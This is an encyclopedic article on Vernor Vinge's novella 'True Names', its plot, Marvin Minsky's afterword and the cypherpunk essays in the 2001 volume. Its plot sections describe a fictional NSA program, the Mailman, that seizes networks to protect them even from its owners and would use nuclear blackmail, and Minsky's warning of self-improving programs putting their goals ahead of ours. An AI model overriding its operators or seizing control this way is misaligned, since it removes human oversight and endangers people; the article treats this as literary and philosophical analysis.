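# Vernor Vinge's "True Names" and the 2001 volume "True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier"

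## How the novella was written and what happens in it, 1979 to 1981

"True Names" is a science fiction novella by the American mathematician and writer Vernor Vinge (1944–2024). Dell published it in 1981. In it, two hackers hunt an unseen rival through a shared virtual world and, to beat it, briefly take over nearly all the world's computers. The rival turns out to be a runaway government program. Vinge was one of the first writers to treat a computer network as a place where people meet under assumed identities, and some programmers and privacy activists have named the novella as an influence on their work. In 2001 Tor Books reissued it in "True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier", a volume edited by James Frenkel that also includes an afterword by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and essays by computer scientists, cryptography activists and writers.

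### Vinge and the TALK program

Vinge earned his doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971 and moved into computer science in the mid-1970s, according to the biographical note in *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (Vinge 1993). He taught both subjects at San Diego State University until he retired in 2000. In *A Scientist's Art*, a New York Times profile, he told Hafner (2001) that classes on networks and operating systems gave him a steady supply of story ideas. He had published science fiction since 1965, but his own list shows no new fiction between the novel *The Witling* in 1976 and "True Names".

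Few people outside universities, the military and their contractors used a computer network in 1980. The Arpanet, the US Defense Department's research network and a forerunner of the internet, connected only about two hundred machines. People working from home, as Vinge did, usually dialled a single computer by telephone and read lines of text. In *Singular Visionary*, he told the Wired editor Kevin Kelly that in 1978 or 1979 his university acquired a small PDP-11/44 computer with a few dial-in lines, and that he bought an expensive display and a 300-baud modem, which carried about thirty characters a second.

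One day another user of the same machine started a conversation with Vinge through TALK, a program that let two people type messages to each other. The historian Janet Abbate, in *True Risks?*, quotes Vinge's account of it from his introduction to the 2001 volume. The stranger claimed an implausible name, Vinge answered with another, and each tried to find out who the other was. Vinge finally gave up and said he had to go, because he was a personality simulator (a program that imitates a person in conversation) and would give himself away if he kept talking. Afterwards he realized that he had just lived through a science fiction story. The exchange already contained much of the novella, in which people behind false names try to discover each other's real ones and a program might pass for a person if the conversation is short enough.

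Vinge (1981) dated *True Names* June 1979 to January 1980. He wrote in his introduction that it was his first story written on a word processor, a detail the review site SFcrowsnest noted in 2026 in *True Names And The Opening Of The Cyberscience Frontier by Vernor Vinge*. By his own count it was 30,108 words, too long for most anthologies and too short for a book of its own. Dell had a series for work of this length, and in February 1981 published it with George R. R. Martin's novella "Nightflyers" in Binary Star #5, a $2.50 paperback that Frenkel also edited. "True Names" was a finalist for the Hugo and Nebula awards, the two main prizes in American science fiction, but won neither. In 2007 it received the Prometheus Hall of Fame Award, which the Libertarian Futurist Society gives to older works.

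### The Other Plane

Vinge set the story some fifty years after the founding of the Arpanet, so around 2020 or a little later. Most people in it use an ordinary "data set", a screen with hand pads. The skilled hackers, whom Vinge calls warlocks, use a Portal, whose five electrodes stick to the scalp, read the brain's electrical activity and send faint signals back. The user has to drift into something like a daydream before the signals make sense. The Other Plane then appears, a landscape of swamps, castles and monsters that stands for the world's data networks.

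This full sensory world needs little data because the Portal link carries only cues. A typical link runs at about 50,000 baud, some 170 times the speed of Vinge's modem but still, in the story, far less than a flat video picture needs. The damp that the hero feels through his boots comes from his own imagination and subconscious. Vinge compares the effect to the way a few dozen words of description can call up a whole scene for a willing reader. Unlike a reader, a traveller on the Other Plane can act on the scene, and it responds. He must also interpret the cues correctly, because if he imagines whatever he likes, he loses the connection and wakes up in his chair.

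Each piece of scenery therefore corresponds to something in the computer network. A row of stones through a swamp is a chain of routines leading from one network to the next, and choosing a stone means choosing a route. Deathspiders hang over the path, and each species requires a different gesture, much as a system requires a password. A ledge high on a mountain is a communications satellite in a distant orbit, where computing is cheap because signals take a noticeable fraction of a second to travel there and back. Two animals that speak in "beast language" are encrypting their messages. The walls of the castle where the warlocks meet are part of a program's logic, so a visitor cannot walk through them, just as a user cannot open a file without permission.

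The characters disagree about why their virtual world looks like magic. Some think that spells and castles suit the mind better than files and protocols, and that governments lag behind because they refuse to indulge in fantasy. The hero partly agrees, but thinks the main reason is that such a world is fun.

### What a true name gives away

Vinge opens the novella with the folklore that an enemy who learned a sorcerer's true name could enslave or destroy him with common spells. In the story, a true name is a person's legal identity, and the Other Plane offers no protection to someone whose identity is known. Every warlock has a body in a particular house, a tax number and a licence to use a data set. An opponent who beats a warlock inside the Other Plane can throw him out and perhaps make him lose some unsaved memory, but one who knows his true name can have him arrested, watch everything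 his home computer does, or kill him, which the warlocks call the True Death.

So they hide their real names even from their friends, and hunt for one another's as a sport. The hero once spent months searching government photograph files for the suspiciously ordinary face of a colleague called the Slimey Limey, and found nothing. The witch Erythrina discovered that a less careful warlock, Wiley J. Bastard, sells life insurance in Peoria, and she has since read everything he sends or receives.

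### The plot, up to the surrender of power

Roger Pollack writes interactive novels in the forests of Northern California. Agents of the Department of Welfare drive up to his house and tell him that he is Mr. Slippery, a member of the Coven, the most famous group of warlocks. They identified him by watching a list of novelists, having guessed that some of the best hackers would be gifted artists. They never traced his connections. Their leader, Virginia, threatens to take away his licence, which would make him unemployable in a country where 98 percent of jobs involve a data set. To stay free, he must spy on the Coven and find out who the Mailman is.

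The Mailman frightens the government because he seems to want control. For thirty years federal departments have left their planning to programs that allocate resources, suggest laws and outline military strategy, and somebody has been rewriting these programs. Investigators noticed only because a few offices of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper, and these did not match the computer records. Investigators could check programs directly only in the older departments. About 30 percent of those showed tampering, and an agent tells Pollack that a large team of technicians and lawyers would have needed months to make just the changes already found.

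The Mailman appears in the Coven's castle only as a teleprinter in a corner of the hall. A member types a message, and an hour or a week later the machine prints a reply that may run to thousands of words. Two members already work for him: DON.MAC, who appears as a robot with a human face, and the unlucky Wiley. They offer the prospect of wealth and political power.

Erythrina takes Mr. Slippery aside and admits that she is scared. She has learned from Wiley's messages that the Mailman claims credit for a recent coup in Venezuela, meant to prove that whoever controls a country's data services can control the country. According to the messages, DON.MAC is Venezuela's secret ruler, but she doubts it. In two thousand hours of watching since the coup, she has detected no living person behind DON.MAC's image, and she believes that the Mailman learned his real name, killed him and replaced him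 with a simulator.

She also argues that programs produce the Mailman's quick reactions, while the living part of him really does need at least an hour to answer. A signal takes that long to go out and back only if the sender is half an hour away at the speed of light, around the asteroid belt, where no human has ever been. She concludes that the Mailman is an alien invader. A patient civilization could send a single ship, rather than an expensive fleet, to any planet that had just entered its computer age and conquer it through the planet's own data systems. Mr. Slippery does not believe in the aliens, but he accepts the rest of her theory.

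When the government confirms that outsiders were behind the Venezuelan coup, Virginia's superiors give the two hackers access to federal files through an old Arpanet entry point in Laurel, Maryland. They search five years of transmissions from space probes in three minutes and find no hidden signal, so they take over more computers. At first the flood of data, ten million telephone calls at once and a continent's video, is almost painful. Erythrina realizes they can use the captured machines to sort the input before it reaches them, as parts of the brain do with the senses. Mr. Slippery's awareness spreads through the network until his old self is "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become".

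They follow the trail into the military's systems and break into those as well. The government, by now more afraid of its helpers than of the Mailman, sends helicopter gunships to destroy Pollack's house. He changes their orders so that they drop their bombs in an empty part of the Pacific. Then he tries to take control of an orbiting laser that is aiming at him and finds that something stronger already controls it. Erythrina destroys that laser with another one.

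The opponent shows itself as DON.MAC and makes an offer. It argues that the three of them are gods now and that the government can never risk letting Mr. Slippery live, so they should rule together. To emphasize the point, it sets off three nuclear warheads in their silos in Utah. Erythrina has been listening for the small inflexibilities that give a simulator away, and she announces that DON.MAC is one. At that moment she vanishes, because DON.MAC has worked out roughly where she lives and cut off power and communications to a suburb of Providence, Rhode Island.

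Only her faint voice remains, on a roundabout connection. Mr. Slippery could restore her link by pointing a military antenna at her building, but he would need her address, and the government will learn whatever he learns. She hesitates, then tells him she is Debby Charteris, of 4448 Grosvenor Row. She rejoins the fight through a Japanese data centre, and they erase DON.MAC copy by copy. They also scramble a vast amount of unintelligible code in the military network, without knowing what it is.

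They now control every connected computer on and near the Earth, and, as DON.MAC argued, the government has every reason to kill them if they step down. Erythrina says that they could rule, and Vinge leaves no doubt that she is right. But she has simulated it, and she tells Mr. Slippery, "You can't do it and neither can I". To subdue the military units that are still independent, they would have to use nuclear blackmail and destroy four, maybe six, major cities, or more if they have missed any command centres. People would then organize outside the networks, where the two could not see them, and the pair would need a human secret police to deal with that. They would end up worse than the government they had replaced.

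The exchange is short, and they mostly weigh what would be lost. Neither appeals to the law or to the government's right to rule, for which they have little respect. Mr. Slippery negotiates a safe surrender and gives up his new faculties one at a time. Erythrina follows, more slowly than seems necessary. Ten weeks later she tells Pollack why, explaining what the Mailman was and what she has begun to do with her own mind.

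### Between "The Shockwave Rider" and "Neuromancer"

Abbate finds only one comparable work of fiction before "True Names", the British writer John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). Brunner also pitted a gifted hacker against federal agents, in a United States that controls its citizens by manipulating information. Everyone in the novel has a computer code that determines their standing, and an expert can forge a new identity or release a "tapeworm", a program that alters records across the network. Brunner's hero uses computers to change events in the ordinary world, but nobody in the book meets anyone or lives a second life online, as Vinge's characters do.

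William Gibson's *Neuromancer* followed in 1984. Brians (2016), in *Study Materials*, reports that most critics consider it the first cyberpunk novel. Cyberpunk is science fiction about hackers and networks in a hard-edged near future. "True Names" came out three years earlier but is a novella, and *Prometheus* (1999), a libertarian science fiction newsletter, called it one of the first cyberpunk works. Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in his story "Burning Chrome", a year after "True Names" appeared.

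Gibson's network is an abstract space of light and geometry, and Abbate observes that its users go there mainly for business and crime. Vinge's warlocks also steal, but they spend as much time talking, and they take trouble over their costumes. SF Encyclopedia's *Gibson, William* describes Gibson's trilogy as being all about escaping the flesh. In "True Names" nobody escapes it for long, because enemies look for a user's physical body and address.

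Gibson's success changed how people read Vinge's story. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* calls the plot "intermittently tangled" but the vision of cyberspace prescient. Salon (1999) repeated an anecdote Vinge liked to tell about a friend who found the novella "too far out" when it was new and "really too conventional" four years later. The second reading would have come about a year after *Neuromancer*.

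Whether Gibson had read "True Names" by then is uncertain. SFcrowsnest asserts that it had a major influence on *Neuromancer* but gives no evidence. Blustein (2003), on a web page at Dalhousie University, cites a passage in chapter 21 of the novel. In it, an artificial intelligence in the shape of a boy tells the hacker Case that people once had to learn a demon's name to summon it, and that Case's own trade is to learn the true names of programs. Blustein thinks the passage is so out of place that it must be an acknowledgement of Vinge. That is possible given the dates, but the belief in true names is ancient, and Ursula K. Le Guin had based the magic of *A Wizard of Earthsea* on it in 1968, so Gibson could have made the same comparison without Vinge's help. Blustein also sees a joke about Vinge in Gibson's next novel, *Count Zero*, where an editor complains of a writer who is fond of capital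 letters and "not much of a stylist", but nothing in those lines identifies Vinge. Neither Blustein nor SFcrowsnest cites a statement by Gibson, so the case for influence depends on resemblances between the texts.

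## The runaway program, the copied mind and Minsky's afterword, 1981 to 1984

Roger Pollack travels to Providence that July because he fears that Erythrina has become a second Mailman. The Slimey Limey, one of the few warlocks left in the Coven, has told him that something like the Mailman is still at work in the networks and that its style reminds him of her. Pollack hides this from the government and buys a ceramic pistol, intending to kill her if the Limey is right. Three teenagers who work as police in her building find the gun and take it. The frail old woman who answers the door first claims to be Debby Charteris's grandmother, but she is Debby herself. She started out as a keypunch operator, punching data into cards, and later helped design the control programs for missile defences and orbiting lasers. Vinge has her explain what the Mailman was.

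### A program that grew by itself

About ten years earlier, a team at the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a kernel, a small starting program that was neither very effective nor very aware. It was supposed to live inside large systems and grow in power and awareness, regardless of the operators' policies or mistakes. The managers stopped the project. Erythrina says that they saw the likeness to Frankenstein, or at least a threat to their own power, and that the program was in any case slow and very expensive to run.

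She can only guess how a copy survived. She says researchers are careless about anything outside their immediate work, and that her colleagues on the laser project lost thousands of megabytes "between the cracks" of their databases. The kernel was small enough to overlook, and once started, it could run unattended. It grew because it was written to grow and because the networks around it became more powerful.

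The Mailman was on Earth all along and needed hours of computing for a few seconds of conscious thought. In the spring she had taken its long delays as evidence that its living part was near the asteroid belt. Faster programs did whatever could not wait. Some played the driver and loader who delivered the teleprinter to the Coven's castle, and another, DON.MAC, fought the battle for the world's computers.

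Pollack sees the point before she finishes. A simulator copies only a person's outward signs, but "being a person is more than symptoms", he says. He reasons that a program that really was a person would need databases so large that existing processors could not run it at the speed of conversation. The two warlocks had looked for a living operator behind the Mailman, human or alien, partly because no simulator had ever fooled them for long. They had not considered that the Mailman might be a conscious program that ran slowly.

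Erythrina estimates that the Mailman had only fifteen or twenty hours of human-type self-awareness, although its programs had been running for "several years". Vinge gives no exact ratio, but if "several years" means three, or about 26,000 hours, then 17.5 hours of awareness implies a mind running roughly 1,500 times slower than a human one. Computer speed would have to double ten or eleven times for the Mailman to reach human speed, or twelve or thirteen times if "several years" means ten. These figures are rough averages, and because the program was growing, the Mailman was probably slower at first and faster near the end. Still, the small number of doublings helps explain Pollack's expectation at the end of the story that everyone will someday own what now takes a planet's resources.

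Erythrina feels some pity for the Mailman, which "was only doing what he had been designed to do". It was taking over the networks to protect them from everyone, "even its owners". The NSA team had wanted protection that did not depend on the operators' decisions, and a program that pursued this goal far enough would have to stop the operators from interfering. She suspects it would eventually have announced itself and used nuclear blackmail to bring the rest of the world into line. She worked this out from the remains of the Mailman's mind, the mass of unintelligible code that she and Mr. Slippery had scrambled after the battle.

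### How Erythrina moves into the network

She has had one stroke and expects another, and in conversation she loses her train of thought. On the Other Plane, a program she wrote compensates by using the Portal's readings to detect when her attention fails. It keeps a backup of the last thirty seconds, forces her attention back and reloads her short-term memory. If the lapse is serious, the program can fill in for her for several seconds. Vinge prepares for this early in the story, when Erythrina freezes for a moment in the castle and Mr. Slippery assumes that one satellite is handing her connection to another. She now tells him that he may have mistaken her lapses for poor communications, which means that he may already have dealt with the program in her place for a few seconds at a time.

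Her larger plan dates from the few minutes when she lagged behind Pollack in surrendering power. She used them to study what was left of the Mailman, trace it to the NSA project and work out how to make the kernel "accept any input personality". Vinge does not explain how this works. She has since placed an adapted kernel in the network, and she transfers a little more of herself to it each time she visits the Other Plane, which is what the Limey detected. She says that when her body dies she will still exist and Pollack will still be able to talk to her, though she will be as slow as the Mailman until she designs faster processors. She compares herself to Bertrand Russell, who in old age spoke of spreading his interests so widely that he would hardly notice his death. The transfer is still unfinished when the story ends.

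She tells Pollack that he could probably still stop her, and he chooses not to. He has some reason to trust her. She gave him her true name when her life depended on it, and after he surrendered in the spring, she could have kept control of the world's computers but let it go. She has also just told him a secret she could have kept. Pollack reflects that every species must pass through a few years or decades when its future slavery or greatness depends on the goodwill of one or two people. He is thankful that the person is Erythrina and not the Mailman.

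Pollack consents only because he trusts her character, and very little limits what she does next. While they talk, she feeds the listening government agents a false, tearful conversation, so they have no chance to object. She will also deal with any leftover copies of the original kernel herself. In the spring, she refused to rule because it would have meant destroying cities and running a secret police. A copy that spread quietly for decades might need to do neither, so her refusal is weak evidence of how it would behave. On his way to her door, Pollack had told himself that if he survived the visit, she must be innocent, but a secret ruler with nothing to fear from him might also have let him live. Vinge ends the story by looking millennia ahead, with Erythrina still there, and neither character asks how such a long life and so much power might change her.

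### Minsky's afterword

Minsky, who directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, liked the novella enough to make it the subject of a keynote speech at a science fiction awards banquet. According to Abbate, this led to the invitation to write an afterword. She dates the essay to 1983, as does *StillTrueNames*, a web note on the 2001 volume. However, the Bluejay Books edition of "True Names" that contains it was first printed in November 1984 and gives 1984 as the afterword's copyright date. Minsky (1984), a variant text titled *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, is dated October 1, 1984. He may have started earlier, but the documentary evidence supports 1984.

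In the afterword, Minsky asks how people cope with things they do not understand, such as the engines of the cars they drive. He thinks they treat each strange thing as if it were a familiar one. If an architect invents a passage that looks nothing like a door, visitors can still recognize its purpose from a knob or an EXIT sign on the outside, without learning how it works. Minsky interprets the scenery of the Other Plane in the same way. An icon represents what a program is used for, so it has to suit the user's mind, and it can give a false picture of what happens inside the program. He cites the icons of Apple's Macintosh, which had gone on sale in January 1984, as a real example.

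Minsky also expects that people will program by expressing what they want in words, gestures or examples, rather than specifying every step, and that "intention-understanding programs" will write the code. He looks forward to this but warns of three risks.

One is self-deception. People like to think they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it, as if each had an inner self with clear and consistent wishes. Minsky denies that anyone has such a self. If he is right, better communication with the machine will not be enough, because people's wishes are confused.

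Another risk is letting a servant choose the means. The more methods the servant can use, the greater the chance of an accident, and people may discover too late that it has misinterpreted their goals. Minsky mentions W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

Minsky's "ultimate" risk comes from programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful. People will want them for the power, and to avoid working out their own desires. He suggests that if a genie offered you three wishes, you would first ask it to tell you what you want most. With machines this powerful, just "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. The University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*, a broadcast from June 2024, calls this Minsky's biggest fear. That is a fair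 reading, although his warnings take up only a few paragraphs of a long essay that is mainly about the human mind.

Minsky gives the Mailman as an example of a machine with "motives of its very own". This does not fit well with Erythrina's account, in which the program's NSA designers told it to protect the system and left it to find the means. Because the program could also grow, this badly specified goal became a threat to the world. The Mailman therefore illustrates the danger of the badly supervised servant at least as well.

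The rest of the afterword condenses a theory that Minsky later published in full in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He suspects that the brain contains as many as a hundred kinds of computer, which evolved over some four hundred million years. Each represents things in its own way, so they cannot interpret one another's representations and can only trigger one another with simple signals. In his theory, consciousness is the part that specializes in using the others, and it has very little information about how they work.

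Minsky's main example is walking. To turn a corner, you first tip your body towards the inside of the turn, start to fall, and catch yourself with the next step. Hundreds of muscles, bones and joints take part, but you are aware only of deciding to go that way. Minsky thinks people use their minds the same way. When asked how they solved a problem, they can usually say only that the idea occurred to them. He concludes that Vinge's fantasy is a "realistic portrait of our own, real-life predicament", in which consciousness is like a user at a terminal choosing names from a menu. In a 1985 speech that the blogger ^z quotes in *MarvinMinskySpeaks*, Minsky compared consciousness to a door between two big rooms full of hardware, with the outside world on one side and the machinery of the brain on the other.

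The comparison with Vinge's story is limited, because a warlock can inspect and rewrite the program behind the scenery, as Erythrina did with the kernel, but nobody can do this to the machinery of their own mind.

### Would the copy be Erythrina?

Minsky wonders whether the simulated people at the end of the story would be "genuine extensions" of the originals or new beings that merely resembled them. He then argues that a simulated life could be very much like an ordinary one. His example is the table in your dining room, which seems to be a solid thing for putting things on, although physics describes only a crowd of molecules that forces keep near one another. Your brain produces the table as you know it, so on this view everyone already knows what it is like to be simulated by a computer.

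To readers who protest that they do not feel like machines, Minsky replies that they cannot know how a machine would feel unless they are machines, and that a machine need not be able to perceive its own workings. This answers the protest well but does not prove that a computer running the right program would feel anything. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) offers an argument that it would. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with circuits that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour would stay the same. If consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish when a single tiny part was replaced or fade while the person went on insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and infers that consciousness would remain. Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological reject this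 conclusion.

Even a conscious copy might be someone else. Chalmers imagines a computer copying a man called Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, and it seems natural to say that the one with Dave's body is Dave and the other is not. But if the copy is not Dave while the body lives, it is unclear why it should become Dave when the body dies. The objection applies to Erythrina because the kernel is already in the network as she sits holding Pollack's hand in Providence, and a second stroke would not change it.

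A common reply relies on gradual replacement. Suppose circuits replace one percent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. No single step seems large enough to end his existence, and if he survives each step, he survives them all. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, but he is unsure about copying a brain all at once and destroying the original.

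In Chalmers's example, each circuit takes over the work of the tissue it replaces, and there is never more than one Dave. Erythrina too moves a little of herself at a time, but nothing in the story suggests that her brain gives up any of its work to the kernel. The kernel would also be too slow to do that work. It runs 1,500 times slower than normal, so an hour's conversation would take it about two months, and it could have had little more than an hour of awareness in the ten weeks or so since the battle. The transfer looks more like making a copy in stages, except for her attention program, which comes closer to a replacement part because it works at normal speed and does something her brain no longer does reliably.

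*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) disputes the common view that gradual replacement preserves a person while copying creates a new one, even when both produce exactly the same result. If the paper is right, there is one less reason to doubt Erythrina's transfer, but there would still be two of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains that this is a problem for anyone who thinks a person continues wherever their memories and character do, because one person cannot be identical with two. Many who hold this view therefore add that a person survives only if there is a single successor. If copying counts as a way of continuing, this has the strange result that finishing the copy during Erythrina's lifetime would end her existence without harming her body.

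The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that we have reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with us, whether or not that person is strictly us. Chalmers considers this the best answer for people who are hopeful about uploading. If Parfit is right, Erythrina could look forward to the copy's life much as she would to her own, even if she is wrong to call it "truly me". On the rival view that a person is a living organism, she will die. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a mind could be uploaded only if it were an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 percent thought or leaned towards thinking that a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter, while 31 percent thought the person would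 die.

Minsky gives his own answer in *Individual Identities*, a section of *The Society of Mind*. He asks whether your boat would still be yours if someone secretly replaced every board, and says that "same" is always a matter of degree. He also imagines a machine with a chip in place of each of your brain cells. It would think and feel as you do and insist that it was you, and whether it was right would be "merely a matter of words". If you objected that the chips were not perfect duplicates, he would reply that you are not exactly the same as you were a moment ago either.

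Chalmers accepts something like this for ships but less readily for people. He imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. This is a serious difficulty for Minsky's answer, because a woman expecting a fatal stroke wants to know whether she will experience anything afterwards, and the existence of a very similar mind does not settle that.

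For Pollack and everyone else, it matters more whether the copy will behave as she would. Minsky touches on this when he imagines her simulation "unthinkably enhanced" and asks what it would still share with her. Even a perfect copy might lose her scruples as it grew, and she has built it from a kernel designed to keep growing whatever its operators decided.

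## The essays of the 2001 volume and the projects behind them, 1985 to 2001

Minsky's afterword was more than fifteen years old when Tor reprinted it, and most of the essays Frenkel placed before the novella were also several years old. By the mid-1990s the story was out of print. In January 1995 a member of the Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people interested in cryptography, asked whether anybody had scanned it, and May (1995), in *Re*, told him to try used bookstores. Timothy May was a retired Intel physicist who had helped found the list, and his own essay for the volume dates from 1996. The other dated essays are from 1995 to 1999. Vinge wrote his introduction in August 1999, but Frenkel's preface is dated August 2001, according to *True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier* on the bibliographic site Author Wars. Crocker (2002), in *Re*, gives December 2001 as the publication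 date. So at least two years of the delay seem to have come after the contributors had finished.

The contents page in Barnes & Noble's *True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier* lists nine pieces between Vinge's introduction and the novella, by Danny Hillis, May, John M. Ford, Alan Wexelblat, Pattie Maes, Richard Stallman, Leonard Foner, Chip Morningstar with F. Randall Farmer, and Mark Pesce. Sources disagree about a tenth piece, by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Fukuchi (2019), in *Biblio Talk*, a Japanese review, names him as a contributor to the 2001 volume, but the contents page does not list him, and a bibliographic note on Vinge's book also counts nine added pieces. The publisher's blurb for the 2015 e-book advertises Schneier's article as new to that edition, so his article was almost certainly not in the 2001 printing.

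Penguin reissued the volume in Britain in 2016. The reissue kept the old preface and introduction and added four paragraphs by the novelist Hari Kunzru. A reader on LibraryThing describes these paragraphs as background on the novella and its period.

### May and crypto anarchy

Kelly reported that many veterans of the internet credited "True Names" with shaping their ideas about how to govern it. May is the best documented of them. In his essay for the volume, he recalls that a friend handed him a worn photocopy of the novella in 1986 and told him to read it. The story fitted what he was learning about cryptography, especially the work of David Chaum, who had described untraceable electronic cash in 1985. May imagined a whole economy built with such tools, which he called a cryptographic version of "True Names" and of the capitalist refuge in Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*.

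May later told the story without mentioning Vinge. According to *Tim May, Father of 'Crypto Anarchy,' Is Dead at 66* (Epstein, 2018), the idea came out of a 1987 conversation with Phil Salin, an economist who was building an online market for information. May thought that the things worth selling there would be secrets, such as plans for a bomber, and that the sellers would need untraceable payment. The next day he dug out Chaum's article. The two accounts are compatible, because Chaum supplied a method, while the novella gave May a picture of people dealing with one another under false names and the phrase "true names" for what they were hiding.

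In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), May predicted that two people would soon be able to trade and sign contracts "without ever knowing the True Name, or legal identity, of the other". He wrote that governments would try to stop this, and that many of their fears would be justified because anonymous markets would also serve assassins and extortionists, but he expected the technology to spread anyway. In 1992 he and Eric Hughes brought together the first Cypherpunks, who acted out some of the novella's ideas with cryptographic protocols at their first meeting. "True Names" was first on their reading list for new members, and May put it first again in *The Cyphernomicon* (1994), the group's long list of questions and answers.

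May described most of the scheme in *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* in December 1994. A user creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed a message. A pseudonym can therefore last for years, and nobody else can forge it, even though nobody knows whose it is. To hide where a message comes from, the user sends it through a chain of remailers, which are computers that forward mail. The user encrypts the message in layers, and each remailer removes one layer and finds only the next address. About twenty remailers were running at the end of 1994.

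May also relied on reputation to give people a reason to keep promises to strangers who cannot sue them. A pseudonym with a long record of honest dealing is valuable to its owner, who would ruin it by cheating. In a larger deal, an escrow agent can hold the payment until the seller delivers. The payment has to be digital cash. In Chaum's design, a customer disguises the serial number of an electronic note before the bank signs it, so the bank can later recognize the note as genuine without knowing who withdrew it. *Untraceable Digital Cash, Information Markets, and BlackNet* calls this "blinding" the key idea. May admitted in 1994 that cash was probably the weakest link. A pseudonymous Cypherpunk had written an experimental version called Magic Money, but many on the list found it too difficult to use.

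Reputation turned out to be weak too. An escrow agent who cares only about money will stay honest as long as the expected future fees are worth more than the deposits they hold. Evolution, an anonymous online market, had the highest ratings of any when it disappeared with $12 million in escrow, according to *A Hundred Years of Crypto Anarchy*. Vinge's story suggests a further problem, which is that someone else can take over a trusted name, since a valid signature proves only that the signer has the key. DON.MAC had a good name among the warlocks, and if Erythrina is right, the Mailman killed him and then used his name.

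Abbate thinks May misread the novella in connecting it with anarcho-capitalism, a society of free markets without a state. Vinge's heroes have little regard for private property, and power in their world goes to whoever has the hardware and the programming skill. Abbate calls this technocracy, and she sees it in May's plans too. In his essay he professes "very little faith in democracy" and welcomes crypto anarchy because it takes dealings away from "the purview of the mob". He had conceded part of her point in 1994, when he foresaw "a new kind of elitism" in which people who mastered the tools would escape taxes and restrictions that others could not.

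She is right about the story, in which hardly anything depends on buying and selling. She may be overstating May's claim, though. He wrote about building a version of "True Names" with "anarcho-capitalist features", which does not imply that Vinge's story already had them. When he recommended more of Vinge's fiction in 1995, he began with "The Ungoverned", which is about a society without a state.

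Vinge's plot raises a more practical difficulty for May. The agents in the novella catch Roger Pollack outside the network, without tracing his connections. acoup.blog's *Fireside Friday, February 4, 2022* (2022) argues that a cryptocurrency owner, the food he eats and the servers that hold his assets are all in the physical world, where the state can get at them. In 1994 May wrote that no government could shut down a discussion group by means of the network itself, but he left what it might do outside the network as "an exercise for the paranoid".

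### Who may use encryption, and who may break it

When Foner wrote his essay in 1995, US law treated strong encryption as a munition for export purposes. The government's standard, which dated from the 1970s, used a 56-bit key. That allows about 72 quadrillion keys, few enough that a search found the right one in 1997. Abbate notes that in the novella Pollack already distrusts the official routines and prefers ones that leaked from universities over the NSA's objections.

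Foner, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued that the important questions about cryptography were political: "Who gets to use it? Who gets to break it?" He feared that without strong encryption the public would end up in "a panopticon of unimaginable proportions". The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. May and the Cypherpunks preferred technical solutions to legal ones, but Foner's questions are partly about the law, which can decide who gets the technology. *Cryptographic imaginaries and the networked public* similarly concluded in 2018 that the dispute is really over who has access to information and on what scale.

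Wexelblat made the prison comparison in his title, "How Is the NII Like a Prison?" The NII, or National Information Infrastructure, was American officials' name in the 1990s for the network they hoped to see built. In 2007, a University of Maryland course assigned his essay along with the novella and pieces by Foner and Stallman. The course also asked students about the "panoptic sort", the scholar Oscar Gandy's term for the way institutions use personal data to classify people and decide how to treat them. Encryption does little to prevent this when people hand over the data themselves, as customers do.

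Stallman, who founded the free software movement, put his argument into a short story, *The Right to Read*. In 2047, a student named Dan Halbert has a classmate, Lissa Lenz, who needs to borrow his computer. A licensing office tracks who reads each book on it, and sharing books can mean years in prison. Lissa can hardly afford her own reading fees, so she might well read his books. Dan loves her, so he lends her the computer and tells her his password so that the office will think he is reading them. They marry and move to the Moon, where the right to read becomes an aim of an uprising in 2062.

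Stallman argues that enforcing a ban on lending books requires control over much more than books. The future government in his story has outlawed free operating systems and debuggers, which programmers use to examine running software, because a reader could use either to get round the monitor. He published the story in February 1997. The next year a US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, made it a crime to distribute programs that break the digital locks on copyrighted works, and Stallman (2001), in *Can Freedom Withstand E-books?*, wrote that his imagined world was arriving faster than he had expected. In 2009 Amazon remotely erased thousands of copies of George Orwell's *1984* from its customers' reading devices. Stallman also objects to computers that will start only an operating system signed with Microsoft's key. May wanted digital signatures so that individuals could act without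 permission, but these computers use the same mathematics to stop their owners from running the software they choose.

According to Fukuchi, Stallman withdrew the story from the volume's e-book edition to protest the limits that e-books place on readers, and a statement of his reasons replaced it. Barnes & Noble lists the e-book as free of copy protection, but Stallman also objects to shops that record who buys which book and to contracts that forbid sharing.

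Vinge raised a different worry in his 1999 introduction, that terrorism could bring strict controls. By the time the book came out, the attacks of September 11, 2001 had taken place and Congress had passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. The act did not restrict encryption, but Epstein reports that the Cypherpunks list lost readers and influence soon afterwards, and that May thought people "got cold feet" about discussing such things.

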